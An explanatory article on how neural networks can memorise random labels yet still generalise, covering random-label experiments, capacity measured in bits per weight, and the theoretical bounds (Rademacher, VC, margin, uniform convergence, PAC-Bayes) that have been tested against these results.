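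They also tuned the step size and batch size for each set-up, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the settings meant for true labels. These precautions make it unlikely that the runs stopped too early, but they can't rule out better minima elsewhere, so EMC depends on both the network and its training.

Finding the limit also requires more images than the network can fit. Datasets like CIFAR-10 are too small to test large networks this way, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make ImageNet-20MS, a set of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, each 128 by 128 pixels. They trained their networks without augmentation and, by default, without weight decay.

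The networks fitted significantly fewer randomly labelled images than they had weights. A linear model can normally fit any targets if it has as many weights as training examples, so the neural networks used their weights less efficiently by this standard. The number of images they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

With true labels, by contrast, convolutional networks could fit more images than they had weights, but perceptrons could not. A network that has learned to recognise dogs needs no extra storage to fit another correctly labelled photograph of a dog.

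Some of the other comparisons show what the limit depends on:

**Architecture.** Convolutional networks fitted the most images for a given number of weights, followed by vision transformers and then perceptrons. The order was the same with random labels, so it doesn't only reflect how well convolutions suit photographs. Part of the reason may be the number of weights each hidden unit needs. In a perceptron, one unit connected to every pixel of a 128 by 128 colour image needs 49,152 weights, while a convolutional filter of 3 by 3 pixels needs 27 and works at every position. With both true and random labels, making networks deeper added more capacity per weight than making them wider.

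Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way reduced the number of images that convolutional networks could fit. It made no difference to perceptrons, which don't treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. Both kinds of network could fit more samples when Gaussian noise replaced the images. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to separate because they lie further apart, as Zhang and colleagues had proposed.

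With true labels, SGD fitted more images than full-batch gradient descent, but this advantage disappeared with random labels. Weight decay reduced capacity, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that it lowered training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels.

**Number of classes.** Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged CIFAR-100's classes at random to make versions with fewer classes, and trained two-layer convolutional networks on them. More classes made true labels harder to fit but random labels easier. The second result is surprising because a random label carries 6.6 bits with 100 classes and only 1 bit with two, so more classes should have made random labels harder to fit if the networks were limited by the information in the labels.

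Their explanation is that networks tend to group similar images together. With fewer random classes, the network has to give the same label to more unrelated images, which goes against this tendency. A network with more classes also has more output weights, which could account for part of the effect.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated the percentage by which each network's EMC was higher on true labels than on random ones. Networks with a larger percentage difference tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. Across networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, the correlation between the two measures was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for perceptrons.

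These correlations are strong, but the advantage partly measures generalisation itself. A network that generalises well already classifies many of the next training images correctly before it has been trained on them, so it can fit more true labels before reaching its capacity. The advantage would be a more useful predictor if the correlations also held across datasets and many other architectures, but the study examined only a few settings of each factor, using about 3,000 hours of GPU time in total.

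### Why the number of weights is a poor measure

Having more weights than training examples is not a reliable test of whether a network can be trained to fit its labels. A convolutional network with more weights than images may fail to fit random labels, although people often call such networks overparameterised and assume they can fit any labels. One with fewer weights than images may still fit them all if the labels are true.

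The theorems don't support the rule either. Depending on the construction, we could fit ImageNet's labels with 2.83 million shared weights or 612 million separate connections. For large enough datasets, some constructions use far fewer weights than labels. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a network can fit unless we also know how precise the weights are, how the network reuses them and what the inputs look like.

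Two experiments by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that standard networks leave much of their storage unused. In the first, the optimiser adjusted only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into all the weights of a convolutional network. This network could fit many more labels, both true and random, per adjustable number. In the second, they trained networks with four times as many weights at 8 bits instead of 32, which kept the total number of bits the same. These networks could fit one random label for every four weights, or one per 32 bits.

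### How many bits does each weight store?

Counting bits instead of labels allows fairer comparisons, because one random label may carry one bit and another ten. It also lets a nearly complete fit count. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for language models.

They trained small transformers of the GPT-2 type, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text), drawn independently from a list of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits, and a sequence carries 704. The information that a model has stored is

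stored bits = 704 × number of sequences − sum of −log₂(probability that the model gives to each sequence)

The second term is the number of bits needed to write down the sequences with the model's help. The stored information ranges from zero, if the model only guesses, to all the information in the sequences, if it predicts every token with certainty. As Morris and colleagues increased the number of sequences, the stored information rose to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity.

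The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%. The construction by Vardi and colleagues stores nearly all its information in extra digits, but the trained models stored very little there.

These figures are lower bounds on what the weights could store, since gradient descent may miss better solutions. Training time also matters. When Morris and colleagues looked more closely at one model, it had stored less information from the two largest datasets than from the smaller ones by the end of training, and they expected the amount to keep rising with more epochs.

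The number of bits a network can store per weight depends heavily on the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small two-layer transformers, but gave each four-token input only one random label. Their networks stored about 0.785 bits per weight, less than a quarter of the earlier figure.

Song and Ye also measured how long it took to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. The time depended mainly on *f*, the information in the labels divided by the network's estimated capacity:

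epochs ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 *f*)

A network needs about 37 epochs to fit random labels that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to fit enough to fill half. The formula was fitted only up to *f* = 0.51, and its constants are specific to the small networks used. But if image networks behave similarly, an ordinary training run will end long before the network is full, and any capacity estimated from it will be too low.

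| Network | Random data | Bits stored per weight | Had it reached its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 16-bit weights | sequences of 64 tokens | 3.51 | Yes, a plateau |
| GPT-2 type, 32-bit weights | sequences of 64 tokens | 3.83 | Yes, a plateau |
| Transformer with two layers | one label per four tokens | 0.785 | Approximately |
| Convolutional, 8-bit weights | one of 10 labels per image | 0.83 | Yes, by EMC |
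| Inception V3 | one of 1,000 labels per image | about 0.5 | Unknown |
| Small Inception | one of 10 labels per image | 0.1 | No, it fitted every label |

The value for the 8-bit network follows from one label per four weights, at 3.32 bits per label. It is close to Song and Ye's result, although the networks and the data have little in common. Both values are far below those for the language models, probably because a network has to recognise an input before it can return the right label. The calculation counts only the information the network returns, and leaves out whatever the weights need to store for recognition. With one label per input, the network returns at most 10 bits for each input it recognises. In a sequence of 64 tokens, the first few tokens are enough to identify the sequence, and each of the others adds 11 bits.

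There is still little evidence for image networks. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) notes that the capacity of convolutional networks does not yet seem to be well studied, and finds only one earlier theorem on it. For measurements, it cites Sablayrolles and colleagues, who in 2018 increased the number of randomly labelled images until training accuracy fell. Nobody appears to have published a plateau in bits per weight for a network the size of Inception V3, so we don't know how close Inception V3's half a bit per weight came to the limit.

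## Which explanations of generalisation does the result rule out?

The result rules out any explanation that applies equally well to a network trained on random labels. A network trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels have the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser, but only the first generalises, so none of these can be the whole explanation. The result also rules out Rademacher complexity, VC dimension and uniform stability, the main candidates from learning theory in 2016, for the same reason. Weight decay and dropout improve test accuracy, but networks can generalise without them. The result doesn't rule out measures that depend on the trained weights or on the data, though theorists still disagree about how much these can explain.

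### The argument

Learning theorists usually try to explain generalisation with a bound of the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term

The standard bounds hold for any source of data, apart from rare unlucky samples, so they must also hold for images with random labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the small Inception network had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 9.78%, so the complexity term must be at least 90.22 percentage points. If the term is the same for the true labels, the bound guarantees a test accuracy of at most 9.78% for them too, which is no better than guessing. The network reached 85.75% on the true labels without explicit regularisation.

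A property shared by the true-label and random-label runs can still contribute to generalisation. The perceptron with three hidden layers fitted the random labels as completely as the Inception network did, but its test accuracy on the true labels was only 52.39%, so architecture matters. However, an explanation based on architecture has to include how convolutions suit photographs and their true labels, because the network trained on random labels also had convolutions and did not generalise.

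### Rademacher complexity, VC dimension and stability

*Rademacher complexity* is close to a mathematical version of the random-label test. Take *n* inputs and a class *H* of functions that each answer +1 or −1. Draw a random sign σ for every input, find the function in *H* that matches the signs best, and average its score over many draws of the signs:

*R* = average over σ of [ max over *h* in *H* of (σ₁*h*(*x*₁) + … + σₙ*h*(*x*ₙ)) ÷ *n* ]

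Each product is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so the score is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. A class with a single function has *R* = 0, and a class that can produce every labelling has *R* = 1.

*R* is small for some classes. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, give the example of linear functions whose weight vectors have length at most α, on inputs of length at most β. With *n* inputs, *R* is at most αβ/√*n* for this class. If αβ is 10, *R* is below 0.05 with 50,000 inputs.

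Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from a standard bound that contains this quantity. For two classes it comes to

test error ≤ training error + *R* + 3√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

The bound holds for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 images and δ = 1%, the last term is only 0.022, so the bound depends mostly on *R*. If *R* is 0.1, a classifier that fits its training set perfectly has a test error of at most 12.2%. If *R* is 1, the limit is 102%, which is useless because test error can't exceed 100%.

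Zhang and colleagues conclude that *R* is close to 1 for the networks they tested. Their datasets have more than two classes, but we can convert ImageNet's labels to signs by calling 500 of its classes +1 and the other 500 −1. A random label then gives a random sign, and a network that fits the label also fits the sign. Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels, so *R* is at least 0.952 − 0.048 = 0.904. One draw of the labels is enough for this estimate because, with over a million signs, the score hardly varies between draws. The true *R* could be higher, since it depends on the best possible weights, which training may not have found. Even with *R* at 0.904, the bound can't guarantee a test error below 90%, while guessing between two classes would give an error of 50%.

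The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of a class of models is the size of the largest set of points that the class can fit under every possible labelling. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points (not all on one line) in every possible way but fail for some labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Generalisation bounds based on VC dimension are useful only if the training set is much larger than the VC dimension. A network that can fit any labels for its *n* training images has a VC dimension of at least *n*, so these bounds put no useful limit on its test error.

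Fitting a few random labellings doesn't show that the network can fit them all, but this makes little difference. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of binary classifiers that can produce even half of all the labellings of *n* points has a VC dimension of about *n* ÷ 2 or more, which is still far too large for a useful bound.

A training algorithm is *uniformly stable* if replacing one training example never changes the trained model's loss on any example by more than a small amount β. The average generalisation gap is then at most β. Because the definition covers every possible training set, β can't depend on whether the labels are true.

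Random labels show that β is large for these networks. Suppose we replace one randomly labelled CIFAR-10 image in the training set and retrain the network. The original network gave the removed image its assigned label, but the retrained one can only guess that label. The chance of an error on this image rises from almost zero to about 90%, so β must be around 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this also explains why an earlier stability analysis of SGD, by Hardt, Recht and Singer, allowed only very few passes over the data. The argument doesn't rule out weaker definitions of stability that take the actual data into account. However, the weakest of these is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap itself, so it doesn't explain generalisation until someone derives it from other facts about the network.

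### Explicit regularisation

To find out how much regularisation contributes, Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on ImageNet's true labels with different regularisers switched off:

| Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best test accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.18% | 77.84% | not given |
| Yes | No | No | 92.33% | 72.95% | not given |
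| No | No | Yes | 90.60% | 67.18% | 72.57% |
| No | No | No | 99.53% | 59.80% | 63.16% |

Without any regularisers, the network still classified 59.80% of new images correctly, about 600 times the chance rate. Regularisation therefore can't be what makes generalisation possible. It still helps a lot, since removing it nearly doubled the test error, from 22% to 40%. Augmentation alone recovered 13 of the 18 percentage points lost, which makes sense because it adds information about the task, such as the fact that cropping a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label.

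The last column shows how much early stopping might help. With weight decay alone, test accuracy peaked at 72.57% and then fell by more than five points, so stopping at the peak would have been almost as good as using augmentation. These peaks slightly overestimate the accuracy early stopping would give, because Zhang and colleagues picked them using the same images they tested on.

On CIFAR-10, regularisation made less difference. Weight decay alone raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%, and random cropping alone raised it to 89.31%. Using both gave 89.05%. Removing batch normalisation, which people don't usually add for regularisation, lowered accuracy by nearly four points.

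Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling the generalisation gap. Their figures support the claim that it isn't necessary, though models lose accuracy without it. The figures also support the claim that weight decay and dropout aren't sufficient, since Inception V3 fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels with both switched on. They don't show whether augmentation, the regulariser that helped most on true labels, is sufficient, because it was left out of the random-label runs on ImageNet.

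Zhang and colleagues also argue that a better architecture brings bigger gains than regularisation. They note that Inception V3 without regularisation reached a top-5 test accuracy of 80.38% on ImageNet, close to the 83.6% of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. These figures don't really support the claim, because regularisation raised Inception V3's accuracy by 13.5 points, to 93.92%, which was only 10.3 points better than AlexNet. The CIFAR-10 results support it better, because replacing the three-layer perceptron with the Inception network gained 33 points, ten times as much as full regularisation.

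### What the argument leaves open

A capacity bound has to hold even for the worst function that fits the training data. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2019) argue in *Rethinking Generalisation* that this is too strict, because a network will generalise if the great majority of the functions that fit the data are good, even if some terrible ones fit too.

In their simplest model, the expected test error of a perfect fit chosen at random is

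*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *a* describes how rare good functions are in the function class. For ten equally common image classes, *b* = *a* ÷ 9. With 50,000 examples, the expected error is 2% if *a* is 1,000 and 62% if *a* is 100,000. The formula doesn't include the size of the function class, as long as the class is large enough to contain a perfect fit.

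This removes the apparent contradiction between capacity and generalisation. When the labels are random, every function has an expected error of 90% on new CIFAR-10 images, so no fit is good. The same network, with the same capacity, might have mostly good fits when the labels are true. But *a* is very hard to calculate for a real network, and Marcu and Prügel-Bennett worked out the distribution of good and bad functions only for Boolean functions and the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. Their model also assumes that training is equally likely to find any of the perfect fits. It shows how generalisation could work, but it is not direct evidence that most fits are good in an image network.

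### Margins and the size of the weights

Bartlett and colleagues looked for a measure of the trained weights that distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. The measure starts from the *margin*, the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the classification is correct, and a large one suggests that it is secure.

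Margins alone are misleading, because doubling the weights in the last layer doubles every margin without changing a single prediction. Bartlett and colleagues therefore divide the margins by a measure of how strongly the network can amplify its input. For a ReLU network with *L* layers, the basic version of this *spectral complexity* is

*S* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*_L) × [(*b*₁/*s*₁)^⅔ + … + (*b*_L/*s*_L)^⅔]^(3/2)

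The spectral norm *s* of a layer is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any vector. To get *b*, we take the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights and add these lengths up over the layer. The bound is then roughly

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + ‖*X*‖ *S* ln(*W*) ÷ (γ*n*)

where ‖*X*‖ measures the overall size of the inputs, *W* is the width of the widest layer, and γ is any positive margin we choose. (This leaves out a constant, some logarithmic factors and a small term for unlucky samples.) The number of weights does not appear directly. A network gets a good bound if it classifies most of its training images with large margins relative to *S*.

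AlexNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using plain SGD with the same step size and no regularisation. The raw margins were similar in the two runs. After normalisation, the margins on random labels were clearly smaller, so the generalisation bound was worse for the network that failed to generalise. The product of the spectral norms also tracked the gap between training and test error. It kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing by the margins removed this growth.

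This measure passes the test that Rademacher complexity for the whole class fails. It also fits the regularisation results, because weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins and only a small effect on CIFAR-10 test accuracy. But the measure is an unreliable guide to generalisation. The normalised margins were about as small for CIFAR-100's true labels as for CIFAR-10's random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. Even so, networks trained on CIFAR-100's true labels normally classify new images far better than chance, which no network can do after training on random labels.

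The bound shows that a network with large normalised margins generalises, but it doesn't explain why SGD finds such a network when the labels are true. This is the main question, and Bartlett and colleagues list it as an open problem.

### Can uniform convergence fail even for the trained networks?

All the bounds on function classes above, including the margin bound, depend on *uniform convergence*, which means that for almost every training set, the training error is close to the test error for all functions in a class at once. Zhang and colleagues showed that this fails for the class of all functions a network can represent. Theorists responded by shrinking the class to functions that SGD is likely to find, usually by limiting the size of the weights.

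Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that these newer bounds can grow with more training data even as the test error falls. They trained a five-layer perceptron on different numbers of MNIST digits, with one image per SGD step, until it classified 99% of the training digits with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to *n*^−0.43, where *n* is the number of training images, but the bounds increased at least as fast as *n*^0.68. With ten times as many images, the test error would fall by more than 60%, while the bounds would grow almost fivefold or more. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values on larger training sets. They behaved better with larger batches, so the problem depends partly on the training settings.

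They then constructed an example in which any bound of this kind must fail, even if it covers only the functions that training actually produces. It works as follows:

1. Each input has a signal and a noise part. The signal depends only on the label, which is +1 or −1. The noise consists of *D* random Gaussian numbers, where *D* is much larger than *n*, scaled so that their squares add up to about 32.
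2. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights then point in the right direction, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.
3. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the score for the right label. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the noise weights and contributes close to zero (about ±0.3 if *D* is 10,000 times *n*). The classifier is almost always right.
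4. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds 32, for a total of about 36.
5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the signal and label. The noise contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong.

The reversed dataset is just as likely a training set as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence therefore requires the classifier's error on the reversed dataset to be close to its test error, but the classifier gets every reversed example wrong even though its test error is almost zero.

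A bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky training sets, at most a quarter under the theorem. Every training set has a reversed partner, so excluding one set from every pair would mean excluding half of all training sets. Some pairs therefore remain, and the best possible bound is almost 100%, even though every classifier it covers has a tiny test error.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They placed two classes of points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Its test error fell as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple overall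 but have tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions hardly affect new inputs, but they cause uniform convergence to fail.

The argument is stronger than the one from random labels because it covers bounds tailored to the training algorithm. But it doesn't affect one-sided bounds, which only limit how far the test error exceeds the training error, because the classifier in the construction does worse on the reversed training set than on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided. They also don't rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularisation, a caveat that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats. Their examples are artificial, so they show that uniform convergence can fail for a network that generalises, but not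 that it does fail on ImageNet.

### The replies, and where the dispute stands

Chatterjee and Zielinski explain that the result does not contradict the classical theorem that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability in the theorem requires success on every possible distribution of data, whereas the puzzle about deep learning concerns particular algorithms on particular distributions.

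The most direct reply came from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained classifier in examples like these, but propose applying it to a *surrogate*, a similar classifier that is easier to analyse. The generalisation gap then splits into three parts:

gap of the classifier = (its test error − the surrogate's test error) + gap of the surrogate + (the surrogate's training error − its training error)

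Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part, which is the surrogate's own gap. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, we could get a surrogate by setting the classifier's noise weights to zero. The surrogate has few nonzero weights, so its gap is easy to bound, and it agrees with the original classifier on the training set and on nearly all new inputs.

But something other than uniform convergence must show that the two classifiers agree on new inputs. In this example, the proof uses the fact that new noise is almost perpendicular to the noise weights, which is also the main reason the original classifier generalises. The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the mathematics. Negrea and colleagues describe their method as dividing the explanation into a part that uniform convergence covers and a part that it doesn't. They apply it to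 linear regression and to a constructed classifier similar to Nagarajan and Kolter's. Nobody yet knows the right surrogate for an image network, or how large each part would be.

The dispute was still open in September 2026. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it remains unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks. They list the papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter among the negative results, and also cite several positive results, some of them for compressed networks or networks with randomised weights.

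They add that a valid bound would explain only why a network doesn't overfit, not why it fits real data. Suppose we are looking for a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 and know that *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11. The obvious guess, *f*(*x*) = *x*, fits these values, but so does the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19, which gives *f*(0) = 9 instead of 0. Each function belongs to a family of only 361, so a bound based on the size of the family is the same for both. To explain why image networks work, a theory would also have to show why the functions that SGD tends to find include good classifiers of photographs.

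## How can a network that is able to memorise its training set still generalise?

A network can memorise its training set and still generalise because many settings of its weights fit that set perfectly, and training tends to find settings that also work on new images. Researchers have described these settings as having small weights or short descriptions, and have proofs for both ideas in some cases. Some memorisation is harmless, and it can even raise test accuracy when a dataset contains many rare kinds of image. Nobody has fully explained why the settings that training tends to find work so well on photographs.

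### Solutions with small weights

*Implicit bias* is the preference of the architecture and the optimiser for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. It is easiest to analyse in a linear model, which multiplies each of an image's *d* numbers by a weight and adds up the products. If there are fewer training images than weights, infinitely many settings of the weights can fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues work out which of them SGD finds when all the weights start at zero:

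1. At each step, SGD takes a training image *x*ᵢ and subtracts step size × prediction error × *x*ᵢ from the weights. It therefore only ever adds multiples of training images.
2. The final weights must then have the form *w* = α₁*x*₁ + … + αₙ*x*ₙ, a weighted sum of the training images.
3. A perfect fit requires *w*·*x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for every image. Substituting the sum for *w* gives *n* equations with *n* unknowns, the αs. If no training image is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have exactly one solution.
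4. Any other perfect fit equals *w* + *v*, where *v* changes none of the predictions on the training images, so *v*·*x*ᵢ = 0 for all of them. This makes *v* perpendicular to *w*, and by Pythagoras's theorem |*w* + *v*|² = |*w*|² + |*v*|².

SGD therefore ends at the perfect fit with the shortest weight vector, called the *minimum-norm* solution. For a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5, the weights (5, 0), (−5, 5) and (1, 2) all fit perfectly. With a step size of 0.1, SGD moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and approaches (1, 2). This solution has a norm of 2.24, compared with 5 for (5, 0).

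The derivation doesn't depend on whether the labels are true. Given random labels, SGD finds the minimum-norm solution for those labels, and that solution is useless on new images. A preference for small weights can explain generalisation only if the true labels happen to suit functions with small weights.

To see how well they do, Zhang and colleagues used kernel methods. The images appear in the equations in step 3 only as products *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ, which measure how similar two images are, so we can replace these products with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. The Gaussian kernel is close to 1 for nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The classifier scores a new image by adding up its similarities to all the training images, each multiplied by that training image's α. It can fit any labels as long as no two training images are identical, so it can memorise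 as the networks can.

For MNIST, the table of similarities took up 30 gigabytes, and a workstation with 24 processor cores solved the equations in under three minutes. The results were surprisingly good:

| Dataset | Features | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | raw pixels | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Gabor wavelets, which respond to edges | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | raw pixels | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network with 32,000 random filters | 17% |
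| CIFAR-10 | the same, with a penalty on large weights | 15% |

Only the last row used explicit regularisation, and regularisation didn't help on MNIST. On CIFAR-10's raw pixels, the kernel did about as well as the unregularised perceptrons, which got 48% and 49% of the test images wrong. With random convolutional features, it came close to the small Inception network, which had a test error of 14% without regularisation. The preference for a small norm was the same in both cases, so the 29-point improvement must have come from the features. How well a minimum-norm solution generalises therefore depends on how well the features suit the task.

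A classifier can fit the training set perfectly and still generalise badly, even with the same features. For example, we could require it to fit random labels on the test images in addition to the training labels. It would be 100% accurate on the training set, but no better than guessing at the true labels of the test set. Zhang and colleagues note that the norm of such a solution is much larger than the minimum needed to fit the training set.

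Zhang and colleagues also give a counterexample to the claim that a smaller norm means better generalisation. On MNIST, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 with raw pixels and 390 with wavelet features, although the wavelets halved the test error. The comparison is slightly unfair because norms depend on the scale of the features. If we doubled every feature, we could halve every weight and get the same predictions. But this dependence on scale also means that the norm can't serve as a general measure of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues say that minimum norm explains only a very small part of generalisation.

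It is less clear which solutions SGD tends to find in a deep network, or how much this tendency matters. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that good generalisation doesn't require the special biases of SGD. He cites Geiping and colleagues (2021), who trained large residual networks almost as well with full-batch gradient descent as with SGD. He also cites Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random until some fitted the training set, and found that the resulting networks generalised competitively with ones trained by SGD.

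Guessing weights at random is practical only for small tasks, because random weights almost never fit a large training set. But where it works, the preference for weights that generalise must come from the architecture. Weights that fit the data and generalise must take up much more of the space of possible weights than weights that fit the data but don't generalise. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's model, in which training picks a perfect fit at random, would then be more accurate than it first seems.

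### Solutions with short descriptions

A network also generalises if we can describe it in few enough bits. Suppose we choose a code before seeing the training data. The code gives every possible network its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If the string for the trained network has *K* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*n*)

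The proof, which Wilson includes, is short:

1. Take a network that we chose before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*nt*²).
2. In practice, training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all networks at once. We therefore allow each network a failure probability of δ × 2^−*K*, which is tiny for networks with long strings.
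3. Because no string is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most δ.
4. Setting exp(−2*nt*²) equal to δ × 2^−*K* and solving for *t* gives the square root in the bound.

The formula does not include the total number of possible networks, so even an enormous network can get a useful bound if training leads to one of the few settings with a short description.

For ImageNet, *n* is 1,281,167. With δ at 5%, the bound gives:

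| Description | Length *K* | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 million weights of Inception V3, at 32 bits each | 768 million bits | 14.4 |
| The random labels that Inception V3 memorised | 11.8 million bits | 1.8 |
| An illustrative short description | 400,000 bits | 0.33 |
| Length at which the bound would match the real gap with full regularisation | 76,000 bits | 0.14 |

A gap of 1 is 100 percentage points, so the bounds in the first two rows guarantee nothing. The network trained on random labels can't have a description much shorter than 11.8 million bits, because its predictions contain that much information about the labels. The bound therefore correctly guarantees nothing for this network, which fails to generalise, but it can be useful for one trained on true labels.

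True labels make a short description possible but do not guarantee it. Without regularisation, Inception V3 did far worse on the test images than on its true training labels, so it must have memorised many exceptions, which take bits to store. To get a useful bound, researchers usually analyse a compressed version of the network, which may lose many of these exceptions.

### Bounds for actual networks

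Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated what they believed to be the first useful bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They used a *PAC-Bayes bound*, which applies to a network that draws its weights afresh from a probability distribution *Q* each time it makes a prediction:

test error of *Q* ≤ training error of *Q* + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*n*/δ)) ÷ 2(*n* − 1))

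Here *P* is a distribution that we choose before seeing the data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much *Q* differs from *P*. KL replaces *K* ln 2 in the earlier bound. If the weights can vary a lot without raising the training error, *Q* can be broad and KL can be small, because a description of the network can omit most of each weight's digits.

Dziugaite and Roy started from the weights that SGD had found on a two-class version of MNIST. They gave each weight its own variance, then used SGD again to adjust the weights and variances to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound on the test error. The resulting bounds were between 16% and 22%, whereas the error measured on held-out images was about 3%. Bounds based on VC dimension are useless on MNIST even when the first layer has only 72 hidden units. Wilson notes that the PAC-Bayes bound became empty when the MNIST labels were noisy,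 so it passes the random-label test.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) gave the first useful bound for ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They compressed a trained network by setting many of its weights to zero and rounding the others to a short list of shared values. Describing the network then requires only the positions of the nonzero weights, the list, and which value each of those weights takes. They shortened the description further by exploiting the network's tolerance to small random changes in its weights, which hardly affect its predictions.

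Zhou and colleagues also used random labels to check the connection between compression and memorisation. With the same compression method, networks that overfitted more needed more bits. They also proved, more generally, that a training procedure that tends to overfit can't produce networks that compress below a certain limit.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) reduced the size much further by training only a small set of numbers that determine all the weights. This closely resembles the random projections that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used to measure capacity.

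| Work | Dataset | Compressed size | Upper bound on test error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | not compressed | 16–22% | about 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 6.23 KB | 46% | about 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.55% | about 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 358 KB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 94.1% | 99.9% |

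The MNIST results are impressive, since a network that fits in 0.38 kilobytes hasn't stored 60,000 labels. The ImageNet results are much weaker. An error bound of 94.1% guarantees only that the network gets 5.9% of new images right. This is 59 times the chance rate, but Inception V3 got 77.84% right with full regularisation. The bound proves that the compressed network generalises to some extent, but it explains little of ImageNet networks' accuracy.

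In the simple bound, the compressed ImageNet network's size of 46.3 kilobytes adds about 32 percentage points, so most of the 94.1% must come from training error. The compressed network probably misclassified more than 60% of its own training images, which makes it a poor stand-in for a network that fits nearly all of them.

*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) similarly argues that a bound which relies on a large training error measures the quality of the compression and doesn't explain why the original network generalises. It also finds that the KL term in these bounds hardly changes with the training set size *n*, so the bounds improve with more data only because the formula divides by *n*. They don't reflect how extra data changes the difficulty of the learning problem.

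Wilson, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on these bounds, replies that networks trained in a small subspace often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones. This defence is good for simple tasks but weaker for ImageNet, where the compressed network seems to have lost most of its accuracy. He also cites a bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, but it uses a prior fitted to part of the training data, which makes it more like an ordinary test on held-back images than an explanation of what the network learned from scratch.

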